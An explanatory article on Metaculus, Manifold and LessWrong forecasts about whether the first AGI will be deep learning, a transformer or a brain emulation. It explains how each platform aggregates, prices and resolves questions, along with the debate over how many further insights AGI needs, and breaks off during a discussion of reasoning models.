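# Forecasting-platform questions on what kind of AI the first AGI will be

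## What the questions ask and how forecasting platforms work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI, so anyone who writes a forecasting question about it has to supply one. Since 2016, users of Metaculus, Manifold and LessWrong have put probabilities on whether the first AGI will be a copy of a human brain in software, a neural network of the sort now in use, a larger language model, or something nobody has invented yet. Metaculus collects forecasts and combines them. Manifold runs prediction markets with play money. LessWrong is a discussion forum where some posts include questions that readers can answer with a probability.

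Metaculus users were much more confident that the first AGI will be based on deep learning than Manifold traders were that it will be a transformer, the form of deep learning behind most of today's leading language models. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, and the combined forecast of 274 people stood at 95% in a copy of the page from 15 November 2025. The price on Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% in a copy from 23 February 2026, which implies that traders thought it slightly more likely than not that the first AGI will use some other design.

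The two figures do not contradict each other. Transformers are one kind of deep-learning system, so a consistent forecaster cannot assign them a higher probability than deep learning as a whole. The figures come from different people, three months apart, working under different rules, so the 51-point difference cannot be read as the probability that the first AGI will be a deep network of some other design.

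The answer matters for predicting when AGI will arrive. Forecasters can extend existing trends if present methods need only more computing power, data and training, but those trends are a much poorer guide if AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet. The answer also matters for safety research. A researcher who studies how a transformer's attention layers track a name through a paragraph may have to start again with a network that has no such layers. A team that tests whether a model gives false answers under pressure would lose much less work if the design changed, because it needs only the model's answers.

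### Deep learning, transformers and state-space layers

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. To train the network, developers repeatedly run it on examples, measure its error, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The term applies regardless of what the data are, how the network handles a sequence, or whether the network works alone or alongside other software.

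A transformer is a specific kind of neural network, introduced in 2017 by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues in *Attention Is All You Need*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then has to combine information across tokens, since the meaning of a word like "it" depends on the words around it. A transformer does this mainly by attention, an operation that computes weights for the other positions in the sequence at each position and combines their information in proportion to those weights.

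When the network processes "it" in the sentence "The lock is old, so it sticks", it scores how relevant each token is to "it". This example uses only three tokens, with scores of 2 for "lock", 1 for "old" and 0 for "it" itself. The network raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each token also has a value, which in practice is a long list of numbers. Here the values are single numbers, 10, 5 and 0. The result for "it" is 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 5 + 0.09 × 0, or about 7.9, and most of it comes from "lock".

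This standard kind of attention gives every token direct access to every earlier one. The creator of a small Manifold market, *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, says the design dominates language processing because it handles links between distant tokens and is easy to run in parallel. But doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons the model must compute.

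A state-space layer does the same amount of work per step however long the text is, because it carries information along the sequence in a running state of fixed size. Suppose the state is one number, and at each step the layer halves the old state and adds the new input. With inputs of 8, 0 and 4, the state goes from 8 to 4 to 6. The original 8 contributes only 2 of the final 6, and after ten more steps it would contribute almost nothing. Mamba, the best-known network of this type, adjusts how much it keeps according to the input, which helps a good deal, but its state still has a fixed size. Hybrid networks mix state-space or other recurrent layers with attention layers.

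Under the 44% market's criteria, a model counts as a transformer if attention layers do most of the mixing of information between tokens, and a network that relies mainly on state-space layers does not count. The distinction does not affect the 95% forecast, because both kinds of network are deep learning.

A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network trained first to predict text and usually trained further afterwards. A transformer is a neural network with a particular architecture, whatever data it is trained on. Most LLMs are transformers, but engineers can also build them from state-space layers, and a transformer trained only on images is not an LLM. A question about LLMs can therefore have a different answer from one about transformers, even when everyone has today's chatbots in mind.

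### How Metaculus arrives at 95%

Any logged-in user can propose a question on Metaculus. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, moderators choose among the proposals and help edit them. Once forecasting has begun, only administrators can edit the text, and they try to avoid changing the terms.

Each forecaster enters a probability and can revise it until the question closes. The site calculates the community prediction as the median of each person's latest forecast, giving more weight to recent ones. In an FAQ example that ignores the weights, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community prediction is 60%, while a plain average would be 53%. If Bailey withdraws, the community prediction falls to 50%, halfway between the remaining two forecasts.

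Giving newer forecasts more weight makes a large difference on a long-running question. Under the formula that Metaculus has used, the weight of the nth forecast, counting from the oldest, is proportional to e^√n. If all 274 forecasts on the deep-learning question still counted, the newest 21 or so would have half of the total weight. A few dozen active users could therefore move the figure even if a few hundred inactive users left their forecasts unchanged.

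The median also hides disagreement. In a copy from about October 2024, when Barnett's question had 267 forecasters, the median was 95.0% and the mean was 84.8%. That gap could arise if about one forecaster in nine gave a probability near zero and the rest gave one near 95%. The actual forecasts surely didn't split so neatly, but some must have been far below the median.

By default, the site withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. This works well for a question that lasts a year, but the deep-learning question opened in June 2020 and closes at the end of 2099. Ten percent of its lifetime is almost eight years, so a forecast from the summer of 2020 could remain until 2028 without being renewed.

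Administrators settle a question using its resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as Yes or No. For unusually important questions, Metaculus can appoint a person or panel, called a Resolution Council, to decide. Administrators can also void a question, in which case nobody receives a score. They call it "ambiguous" if the facts remain unclear, as might happen if a company announced that its system had passed an AGI test but never released the evidence. They "annul" it if the facts are clear but the question didn't account for them.

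### How a Manifold price forms

The percentage on a Manifold market is a price set by trading; the site does not combine opinions itself. Traders buy YES or NO shares with mana, a play currency that they cannot convert into cash, and a share on the correct side pays one mana when the market settles. At a price of 44%, a YES share costs about 0.44 mana. Someone who thinks the true chance is 60% expects to gain by buying YES, and the purchase pushes the price up.

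The site runs an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and sells from it by formula, so a trader does not need to find a partner. Manifold's *Maniswap* explains the simplest version of the formula, which the site uses in modified form. The program keeps the number of YES shares multiplied by the number of NO shares constant, and the probability equals the NO shares divided by all the shares in the pool. If the pool holds 3 YES and 2 NO, the product is 6 and the probability is 2/5, or 40%. Suppose a trader then spends one unit of money on YES. The program uses it to create one new share of each kind, making 4 YES and 3 NO, and gives the trader 2 YES shares to bring the product back to 6. That leaves 2 YES and 3 NO in the pool, and the probability rises to 3/5, or 60%.

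One small bet has moved the price by 20 points. In a pool a hundred times larger, the same bet would move it from 40% to about 40.2%. Manifold's *FAQ* therefore describes markets with more money in the pool as typically more trustworthy. It adds that trades fill any limit orders, which are other traders' standing offers to buy at a chosen price, before reaching the pool. Either way, the price reflects how much mana people have staked, not how many people hold a view, so one trader who stakes a lot can outweigh twenty who each stake a little.

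On Manifold, the person who opens a market writes its criteria and later settles it, and may use personal judgement. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* asks creators to clarify vague criteria, and warns that moderators may void a vague market whose creator has gone inactive. Moderators can reverse a plainly wrong settlement. If a creator's reading is poor but defensible, Manifold instructs moderators to comment and leave the decision alone. Under the same instructions, if a creator cannot be reached and the market's criteria seem met but are open to interpretation, three moderators can settle it by unanimous agreement. Otherwise, they void it. A market on AGI may stay open for decades, so its creator may lose interest before it can be settled.

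Manifold marks a voided market "N/A" and returns traders' mana. Anyone who had already sold shares at a profit has to return the profit. The transformer market is supposed to be voided if no AGI has arrived by 2049, but its creator cannot do this alone. Only moderators and staff can void a market, and according to the site's FAQ, creators should not count on them to do so.

If they do void it as planned, the 44% is an estimate of how likely a transformer is given that AGI arrives by 2049. Suppose a trader puts the chance of AGI by 2049 at 80% and, if AGI comes, the chance that it is a transformer at 44%. The chance of both is about 35%, but the trader should still pay up to 0.44 for a YES share, because if AGI doesn't arrive, the trader gets a refund and loses only the use of the mana in the meantime. Even a trader who thinks AGI is unlikely can therefore bid the price up.

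### Presence, sufficiency and persistence

The two headline questions ask whether the first AGI will contain a certain ingredient or belong to a certain family. To settle either question, someone has to identify the first AGI and then find out how it is built.

A sufficiency question asks whether existing methods are enough. Sufficiency is a much stronger claim than presence, since a system can contain a transformer and still owe its success to something else. Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* shows how much the probabilities of the two claims can differ. In a copy of 9 May 2026, its nine traders gave 7% to transformers sufficing through scale, 50% to breakthroughs that build on transformers, 5% to large models of a different design, and 38% to a full change of paradigm. That puts the transformer at 57% for presence but only 7% for sufficiency.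 Nine traders make a weak forecast, but the gap comes from the wording of the options and would probably persist with more traders. Sufficiency is also the hardest claim to settle, because somebody must judge which later ideas were breakthroughs and which were refinements.

A persistence question is about whether a method will still lead on a given date. For example, Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* is about whether transformer-like models will hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The market can settle on schedule because nobody has to define AGI or wait for it, but for the same reason it gives only indirect evidence about AGI.

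In a hypothetical case that illustrates the difference, a laboratory invents a memory mechanism in 2029 that lets a model keep what it learns from each day's work. In 2031 the laboratory adds the mechanism to a large transformer, and the combined system is the first to pass an agreed AGI test. The same transformer fails without the mechanism. Earlier, during 2029, networks built from state-space layers overtake transformers on most language benchmarks, and they still lead at the start of 2030.

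In that case, "Will the first AGI be a transformer?" resolves Yes, because attention does most of the mixing in the core network. "Are transformers enough for AGI?" resolves No, because the system needed the memory. "Will transformers still lead on 1 January 2030?" also resolves No, but it could easily have resolved Yes if the date had been 1 January 2029, even though the first AGI would be the same.

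## Two early Metaculus questions: brain emulation and deep learning

Metaculus users have been forecasting the design of the first AGI since November 2016, when the site opened a question on whether it will be a human brain copied into software. In June 2020 Matthew Barnett added a question on deep learning. The forecasts are about 1% for brain emulation and 95% for deep learning. They are not equally informative, because brain emulation is one specific route to AGI, while deep learning covers almost everything that AI laboratories now build.

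### What would count as a brain emulation

To emulate a brain, researchers would scan it finely enough to trace its neurons and the connections between them (the connectome), then write software that reproduces how each neuron responds to incoming signals. If the copy were accurate enough, it should think and behave like the person scanned. The researchers wouldn't need a theory of intelligence, just as a scribe doesn't need to understand a language to copy a page written in it. Nobody knows how accurate the copy would have to be.

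Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?* (2016) draws its background from *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a society of emulated people, or "ems". Hanson assumes that engineers create ems before anyone builds human-level AI by another method, and he works out what would follow. The question was meant to track how likely it is that ems will come first.

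According to the background text of Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, which is the same question under a shorter title, there is general but not universal agreement that a computer could simulate a brain, since a brain is a physical system. The computation and data required vary by many orders of magnitude with the level of detail. If one number is enough to describe each of the brain's very roughly 100 trillion connections, the simulation needs 100 trillion numbers. If the chemistry at each connection also matters, and takes a thousand numbers to describe, the simulation needs about a thousand times as many, and the scanner has to capture the chemistry too. The text cites the Blue Brain Project, a large effort to simulate brain tissue, but notes a lack of consensus on how far such work had come.

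The question resolves Yes if a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.) emulated human" is created before another form of human-level digital intelligence. The emulation must be based on direct simulation of the connectome, with as much of the underlying physical detail as necessary. The competing AI must equal or surpass "most or all core human cognitive capabilities".

The criteria are stricter for an emulation than for ordinary AI. An emulation must amount to a whole, stable person, while ordinary AI needs only "most" of a set of capabilities that the criteria do not list, and no exam or panel decides whether it has them. A judge who wanted to resolve the question early could do so much more easily in favor of ordinary AI.

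The conditions also leave a gap, even though they describe the technology carefully. Suppose that in 2055 a laboratory runs an emulated brain that recognises its relatives, talks sensibly for ten minutes and then breaks down, and that no other human-level AI exists by 2060. The answer shouldn't be Yes, because the emulation didn't last. But Metaculus voids the question only if nobody has "successfully demonstrated" either an emulation or another human-level intelligence, and administrators would have to decide whether ten minutes of sensible talk counts. With the forecast this low, the problem is unlikely ever to arise.

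### How a change in 2018 altered the question

Metaculus originally planned to resolve the question No if neither an emulation nor any other human-level AI had appeared by 1 January 2060. On 20 October 2018 it changed that outcome to "ambiguous", which voids the question.

The edit changes what the percentage means. A forecaster might see a 2% chance that emulation comes first before 2060, a 48% chance that some other human-level AI does, and a 50% chance that neither arrives by then. Under the original rule, this forecaster should have entered 2%. The new rule excludes the case where neither arrives, so a forecaster with the same beliefs should enter 2 divided by 50, or 4%.

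Since the change, the forecast has also depended on how soon people expect ordinary AI to succeed. Suppose the same forecaster comes to think that human-level AI will very probably arrive by 2060, and now gives an 88% chance to another kind of AI coming first and only 10% to neither arriving. The chance of emulation coming first before the deadline is still 2%, but the correct forecast falls from 4% to about 2.2% because emulation now has a smaller share of the cases that count. A decline in the forecast therefore doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters think brain emulation has become less likely.

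The original rule gave pessimists about AI a reason to answer No regardless of what they thought of the two routes. The new rule removes that reason and brings the question closer to its intended comparison. No dated figure is available from around October 2018, so it is unclear whether forecasters responded to the change.

### Why forecasters think emulation will lose

The community prediction was 5% in an early, undated reading, when the question had 408 forecasts. It had fallen to 1.5% in a copy of the page from December 2024, with 429 forecasters, and to 1.3% on the Metaculus page in October 2025, with 434.

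A small group of newcomers and returning users could have produced most of the fall, because the site gives recent forecasts more weight. The newest 27 or so of the 434 forecasts could account for half of the total weight.

Other Metaculus questions on nearly the same event also have very low forecasts. Around October 2025, 88 forecasters gave mind uploading a 1% chance of happening before AGI, and a 2026 copy of the question shows 0.5% from 92 forecasters. Barnett wrote *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* about his own wager with Hanson, who bet that ems would arrive before any AGI built from scratch. In autumn 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

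| Event | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation is the first route to human-level digital intelligence | 1.3% | 434 | October 2025 |
| Mind uploading happens before AGI | 0.5% | 92 | 2026 |
| Hanson wins his bet that ems precede AGI built from scratch | 3% | 71 | Autumn 2024 |
| Mind uploading has happened by five years after AGI | 4.5% | 85 | 2026 |

On every version of the question, the crowd thinks an emulation beating other kinds of AI is a remote possibility. The sixfold difference between 0.5% and 3% is less informative, because the groups are small, the dates differ, and the terms of the bet may differ from those of the other questions.

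Timing explains much of this. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a median answer of November 2073 in October 2025, from 173 forecasters, with a range from January 2042 to 2207. The median on Metaculus' main question about when general AI will arrive was November 2030 in a copy from 2026. Emulation could come first if it arrived unusually early or if ordinary AI stalled for decades, but even the early end of the emulation range is more than ten years after the median date for general AI. The median date for emulation is also 13 years after the date when Metaculus would void the 2016 question.

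Forecasters also don't expect emulation to follow AGI quickly. Metaculus users gave only a 4.5% chance that mind uploading will have happened by five years after AGI, whereas a believer in emulation might hope that AGI would solve the remaining problems in neuroscience within a year or two. Only 85 people answered this strange question, and they may be assuming that scanning living or preserved tissue takes time however clever the scientists are.

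### Hanson's case for emulation

On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson announced an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox on which kind of AGI will dominate first, with Hanson backing emulation. Each staked whatever $3,000 invested in funds resembling the S&P 500 would be worth when the bet was settled. Someone who takes an even-odds bet to make money should think the chance of winning is at least about half, far above 1.3%.

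Hanson argues that a complicated system is usually easier to modify, or to move into a new setting, than to replace with one designed from scratch. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes, for example, contain many details that have adapted to one another and to their surroundings. He regards the human mind as one of the most intricately adapted systems known, and adds that the world economy has adapted to human minds. A machine that inherited most of this detail by copying a brain would therefore have a strong advantage over one whose designers had to reinvent it.

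The argument is better than the 1.3% might suggest, but it depends on copying a brain being the main way to inherit the detail. Large language models acquire some of that detail by training on human writing, from which they absorb facts, habits of reasoning, social conventions and much else that nobody had to program by hand. They don't inherit a whole mind, and some of what makes people capable may never appear in text. But if a system can learn enough of the detail from text, scanning a brain offers much less of an advantage.

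Hanson's bet is also about a different event from the one on Metaculus. It is settled when non-biological intelligence of at least human level first controls more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. Hanson wins if emulation-based systems control the larger share of that machine-run power at that moment. For example, a laboratory might build an ordinary AGI in 2035 that is so expensive to run that only a few copies exist. Emulations might then arrive in 2040, be cheap to run, and soon do most of the world's thinking. The Metaculus question would have resolved No in 2035, but Hanson would still win his bet with Fox. Someone could therefore consistently take Hanson's side of the bet while giving a lower probability on Metaculus, although this alone probably doesn't explain a difference between 50% and 1%.

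### What is known about the deep-learning question

According to Metaculus (2020), Barnett's question opened on 7 June 2020. Forecasting closes on 30 December 2099, and the question is due to resolve two days later. The question's background text introduces the subject with a passage from the textbook *Deep Learning*, which stresses that people do not have to formally specify all the knowledge the computer needs.

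The text also cites Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has discussed the possibility that future AGI will come from deep learning. Christiano uses the word "prosaic" for AGI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Predicting prosaic AGI means claiming that current understanding of intelligence is enough to build it, which is a stronger claim than the one in the question's title. An AGI built as a deep neural network but trained by some revolutionary new method would not be prosaic, though it would still be natural to describe it as based on deep learning.

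The resolution criteria are missing from the archived copies of the page, which date from October 2024, November 2024 and November 2025. These copies therefore do not show how the question defines "based on" or which event will identify the first AGI. The plain meaning of the title is probably enough to settle the question for a system that consists of one large neural network, but not for one that combines a neural network with a hand-written symbolic program, where the answer could depend entirely on the missing text.

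### From 60% to 95%

Deep learning was once a weaker favourite. The community prediction was 60% in an early, undated reading, when the question had 85 forecasts. It had reached 95% by October 2024, with 267 forecasters, and was still 95% in November 2025, with 274.

The success of language models is the obvious explanation. Since mid-2020, deep networks have learned to write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. This is strong evidence against the suspicion, reasonable at the time, that they would remain good at recognising images and imitating prose but never learn to reason or plan, and that a different kind of program would have to supply those abilities. Without dated values between the 60% and the 95%, nobody can tell whether the forecast jumped after a particular model or rose gradually over several years.

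The figure would also rise if forecasters came to expect AGI sooner. A forecaster might think that each decade there is a 20% chance that a wholly different approach will replace deep learning for good. If AGI is 40 years away, the chance that deep learning lasts until then is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If AGI is ten years away, the chance is 80%, even though the forecaster's opinion of deep learning is the same, because a rival has less time to appear.

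The group of forecasters also changed. If the 85 early forecasts came from 85 people, about two-thirds of those who had taken part by October 2024 joined after the 60% reading. These newcomers may have been more enthusiastic about deep learning from the start. People who come to a forecasting site because language models made them curious about AGI are likely to favor deep learning more than the users of 2020 did.

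### The gap between the median and the mean

In October 2024, Barnett's question had a median forecast of 95.0% and a mean of 84.8%. Quite different groups of forecasters could have produced these figures, as two invented groups of ten show.

| Group | Forecasts (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99, 98, 97, 96, 95, 95, 93, 90, 60, 25 | 95% | 84.8% |
| B | 99, 99, 98, 97, 95, 95, 75, 70, 65, 55 | 95% | 84.8% |

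In group A, eight people are very confident and two are not. Those two lower the mean by more than ten points, from 95.4%. The median depends only on the middle of the list. If the most sceptical member went from 25% to 1%, the mean would fall to 82.4% but the median would not change.

Group B has the same median and mean, but everyone in it thinks deep learning is more likely than not. Four of them have substantial doubts. Readers cannot tell from the two published figures whether a group contains a few firm dissenters or a larger number of mild ones. This difference would matter to someone deciding whether to fund research on alternatives to deep learning, because firm dissenters may have a specific alternative in mind, while mild doubters are more likely to be allowing for surprises in general.

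Old forecasts could also explain the gap, because the median gives recent forecasts more weight and a plain mean does not. Suppose the first 85 forecasters averaged 60% in 2020 or 2021 and never updated their forecasts, and the 182 who joined later averaged 96%. Under Metaculus' default rule, the early forecasts would still have counted, and a plain mean of all 267 would be 84.5%, very close to the recorded mean. If something like this happened, the gap mostly reflects a difference between early and late forecasters rather than a disagreement between two camps in 2024.

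The mean had risen by 0.3 points, to 85.1%, on Barnett's page of November 2024, while the median was still 95.0% and the number of forecasters still 267. A rise that small could have come from eight people each raising their forecast by ten points, or from one person going from 10% to 90%.

The choice of average matters because the median implies a 5% chance that the first AGI will not be based on deep learning, while the mean implies about 15%. The median better represents the typical active forecaster's opinion, but informed people may well put the chance above 5%.

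### One narrow route and one very broad category

Brain emulation is usually easy to recognise, because it depends on whether the developers started from a scan of somebody's brain. A laboratory would struggle to hide such a project from its own staff, and would find it even harder to pass off an ordinary chatbot as an emulated person. Deep learning is also easy to recognise today because it is so widely used, but it is hard to imagine what wouldn't qualify.

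Transformers, state-space networks and hybrids all count as deep learning. A successor that learned continually, stored its memories in a new way and needed a thousandth of today's training data would very likely count too, as long as it was still a neural network with many layers. So a critic who is certain that language models will never become AGI can consistently forecast 95% on Barnett's question if the alternative they favor is another deep network.

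The deep learning question would clearly resolve No if the first AGI were something like a brain emulation, a symbolic program with hand-written knowledge, or a learning system that did not use layered neural networks. Taken at face value, the median forecast of 95% for deep learning and the 1.3% forecast for emulation leave 3.7% for all other possibilities, including approaches nobody has thought of yet. Using the mean deep learning forecast of 84.8% instead leaves about 14%. These remainders are rough because the forecasts come from different groups and the two questions have different deadlines.

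Hanson and Fox found that they needed a rule for cases between emulation and other kinds of AI, and Hanson added one to the post after announcing the bet. Their scale runs from an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain to general algorithms of the sort that AI journals were publishing at the time. Whoever settles the bet has to decide which end the actual systems are closer to. The bet is void if it becomes too hard to say whether AGI is based on emulation, or whether machine intelligence is general or of human level. One commenter objected that such an arrangement depends entirely on each side trusting the other to apply the criteria honestly.

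A plausible future project could fall in the middle of that scale. Researchers might record a living brain's activity in great detail and train a deep network to predict it, until the network responded to new situations much as the brain's owner would. The network would be deep learning by any ordinary definition, and it would also be a copy of a particular person. But it would not simulate the connections between individual cells, so the emulation question would probably resolve No. The question would be much harder to resolve if researchers used a scanned connectome as the network's starting layout and then trained it further.

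The hard cases would not affect how Metaculus handled either question today. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the leading AI systems are deep neural networks. If an administrator thought that one of these systems already matched people across most core abilities, they would resolve the emulation question as No and the deep learning question as Yes. Otherwise, they would leave both open.

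## The 2020 LessWrong questions on how many further insights are needed

Barnett's question on Metaculus does not distinguish between a larger version of today's networks and a deep network that took three more discoveries to build. Amanda Ngo and Ben Pace tried to make that distinction in *AGI Predictions*, which they posted on LessWrong on 21 November 2020, five months after Barnett's question opened. The post listed questions on which members of the forum disagreed, and readers could record a probability for each by clicking on a bar. The bars ran on Elicit, a forecasting tool from the research organisation Ought.

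Three of the questions were about the distance between deep learning and AGI:

- Will we get AGI by making only small changes to deep learning, with no further insight as important as deep learning itself?
- Will we get AGI from one to three more insights on that level?
- Will we need more than three breakthroughs on that level?

Ngo and Pace gave "something like GPT-N + RL + scaling" as their example of a small variation. GPT-N means a later language model in OpenAI's GPT series, which had reached GPT-3 in 2020. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Scaling means using a larger network, more data and more computing power.

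The questions defined AGI as a unified system that at least matches any human's ability at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. A system that did the work of an average accountant, programmer and translator would satisfy many looser definitions, but not this one if the best accountants were still better. Someone could therefore consistently think that small variations will be enough to match the average worker but that matching the best will take another insight or two.

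### How the probabilities fit together

Ngo and Pace told readers that the three options are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should not add up to more than 100%. They can add up to less, because AGI may never arrive. A reader who gives 30% to small variations, 45% to one to three insights and 15% to more than three leaves 10% for AGI never arriving. On a market that is voided if AGI never arrives, the same reader would give small variations 33%.

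The third question is about what people will need, while the other two are about what they will get. This difference matters in unusual cases. If AGI requires five insights and nobody ever finds them, the answer to the third question is arguably Yes even though AGI never arrives. If AGI arrives after five insights when two would have been enough, all three answers could be No.

Ngo and Pace also asked whether, before AGI, developers will reach a point where scaling no longer improves AI. They asked a separate question about each of two possible causes. The first was that developers would run short of computing power or data, or be unable to make models any larger. The second was that they would keep scaling but the gains would level off. A reader who gave 20% to the first and 35% to the second should have given the combined question between 35% and 55%, depending on how likely they thought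 it was that both would happen.

Answers about scaling do not imply answers about how many insights are needed, or vice versa. Scaling might stall because a laboratory runs out of text to train on, yet a modest change to its training method might solve the problem without a major insight. Or somebody might find a much better learning rule while larger models were still improving, and reach AGI with it first. The two subjects are surely related, though, since people who expect scaling to stall have more reason to expect that something new will be needed.

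### The missing answers

The crowd's predictions for the three options have not survived, because copies of the post include the questions and comments but not the predictions readers clicked. No commenter gave numbers for these questions either. The closest surviving figure is one reader's 70% chance of another AI winter (a period of reduced funding and interest in AI) before AGI. That reader probably did not expect scaling to lead straight to AGI, though funding can fall for other reasons.

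The best evidence of how people answered is a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given feedback on the questions before they were posted. He considered deep learning a very big deal and was surprised that so many people thought AGI needed more insights on that level. A good number of early respondents must therefore have favoured the second or third option, but his comment doesn't give the proportions.

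Even a complete record would have been only a rough guide. Any LessWrong user could answer, and people could see who had given which probability before giving their own. One commenter asked for the votes to stay hidden until after voting, because seeing them could strongly influence people. Another reader noticed that the answers to three of the post's questions on economic growth and catastrophe determine the answer to a fourth. That reader's intuitive answer to the fourth was 41%, but their answers to the other three implied 47.6%. Unlike Metaculus, the post had no deadline, no scores and nobody responsible for resolving the questions.

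An earlier LessWrong thread from 2020 used Elicit to collect dates for AGI from 14 users, according to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*. One forecaster in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* thought that many people had changed their minds too much because of GPT-3 and that current methods still lacked key insights into general intelligence, but expected researchers to find those insights fairly soon because so much work was going into the field. So a forecaster who expects AGI to require several more insights does not necessarily expect it to be far away.

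### Where the three options came from

For background on the three options, Ngo and Pace pointed readers to "Forecasting AI timelines", to Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and to a comment by Adam Gleave in issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter. Gleave's comment is most likely the newsletter's summary of an interview he gave in August 2019, when he was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The interview transcript is in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019).

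Gleave gave a 10–20% chance that small variants of current techniques would lead to AGI. He treated this as almost the same as saying that the field already had the right algorithms and needed only a few tricks and more computing power. He gave 40–50% to the looser condition that a typical AI researcher of the time could understand a PhD thesis describing the AGI without too much work. He put the chance of something radically different at about 50%.

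The looser condition includes the narrow one, so the figures leave roughly 20–40% for an AGI that uses substantially new algorithms but no deep new theory. Gleave gave this outcome a good deal of weight because AI systems had no great solution to memory, could not really transfer learning between tasks, and needed far too many examples. He could not see one simple trick that would solve all of these problems, though he thought it "somewhat plausible" that current algorithms would do much better with 10,000 times the computing power. He also pointed out that AI had been through several fashions, including hand-written symbolic programs and expert systems, so it would be rather surprising if the current one were right.

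Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter, was more optimistic about existing methods and put about 30% on small variations of them with vastly more computing power and data. In his own interview, he had given 30–40% to AGI using "essentially current techniques", a phrase he called "obnoxiously hard to define".

These are two researchers' opinions from before GPT-3, and they cannot replace the missing LessWrong answers. Gleave said his estimate would rise if more computing power and data led to further milestones. Language models have since reached many, but developers also changed their training methods, so the milestones support Gleave's narrow case only if those changes were small.

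Gleave's looser condition also measures something different from Ngo and Pace's count. He thought that a researcher in the 1970s could have understood a thesis on deep learning, because deep learning applied fairly simple algorithms with a lot of computing power and needed little new theory. A researcher in 2019 might therefore understand an AGI that needed two more insights of that size. Such an AGI would fall under "one to three more insights" in Ngo and Pace's count and also within Gleave's 40–50%.

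### What counts as an insight on the level of deep learning

Jacob Pfau, a commenter on *AGI Predictions*, asked what a typical insight on this level would be and offered his own list.

| Pfau's verdict | Examples |
|---|---|
| On the level of deep learning, in the past | Reinforcement learning, including Q-learning; the original design of the artificial neuron |
| On the level of deep learning, in the future | A successor to backpropagation; a successor to the Q-learning family; an alternative to the standard artificial neuron; full brain simulation |
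| Major, but below that level | Learning from several senses at once without labels; a breakthrough in active learning; learning representations whose parts can be separated and recombined; a solution to adversarial examples |
| Unclear | Breakthroughs in neural architecture search; breakthroughs in research like that on neural Turing machines |

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error, so that training can correct it. Nearly all deep learning depends on it. Q-learning estimates how much future reward each available action will bring. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, such as a photograph of a panda with faint noise that makes the network label it a gibbon. A way to prevent these failures would be very valuable, but engineers could probably add it without otherwise changing how networks work.

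Pfau did not state a general rule, but most of his examples fit this one: an advance is on the level of deep learning if it introduces or replaces a basic part of how systems compute or learn, and below that level if it improves existing parts. By this rule, the transformer is probably below that level. Attention was a new way to combine information across a sequence, but transformers still consist largely of standard artificial neurons and still learn by backpropagation.

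The list also makes it hard to use deep learning as a unit for counting insights. Pfau counts the artificial neuron as one insight and a replacement for backpropagation as another, yet deep learning contains both neurons and backpropagation. If a laboratory replaced the neuron, the learning rule and two other basic parts in a single new design, it could claim one insight, because the result was one successor to deep learning, and the design would fall under "one to three". A critic could count four insights, which would put the same design under "more than three".

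Pfau's list includes full brain simulation as a single insight, so an emulated person would fall under the same option as an ordinary neural network with a better learning rule. Metaculus users give about a 1% chance that the first AGI will be an emulated person.

Advances just below the line pose a more serious problem. Suppose AGI needs better memory, much more efficient learning and a way to transfer skills, and each takes years of research but still uses neurons and backpropagation. Together these advances are more than a small variation, but if Pfau is right, none of them is an insight on the level of deep learning, so this AGI fits none of the three options. Gleave had something close to this in mind when he doubted that small variants would be enough.

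In his reply to Pfau's list, Kokotajlo charitably suggested that the people whose answers surprised him did not think deep learning was a big deal. If he was right, some of the disagreement was about how important deep learning had been, and two people could agree on exactly what research remains and still choose different options. Someone who regards deep learning as the greatest advance in the history of AI may find it hard to imagine needing four more like it, while someone who regards it as old ideas plus faster chips may expect half a dozen more of that size.

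### A test on reasoning models

Language models that reason step by step make a good test because developers built them after the post and they are clearly important. Such a model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve these steps. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two reach the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. A common method adjusts the model's weights in proportion to these differences, which makes the model more likely to write steps like those in the two correct solutions. Developers repeat this process on a very large number of problems.

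One reason to call this a small variation is that a large language model with reinforcement learning and more computing power almost exactly matches Ngo and Pace's own example, "GPT-N + RL + scaling". Pfau's list supports the same conclusion, since it includes reinforcement learning as a past advance, and the networks are still made of ordinary artificial neurons whose weights are adjusted by backpropagation. The method also easily passes Gleave's looser test, because a researcher from 2019 would have no trouble following a thesis on it.

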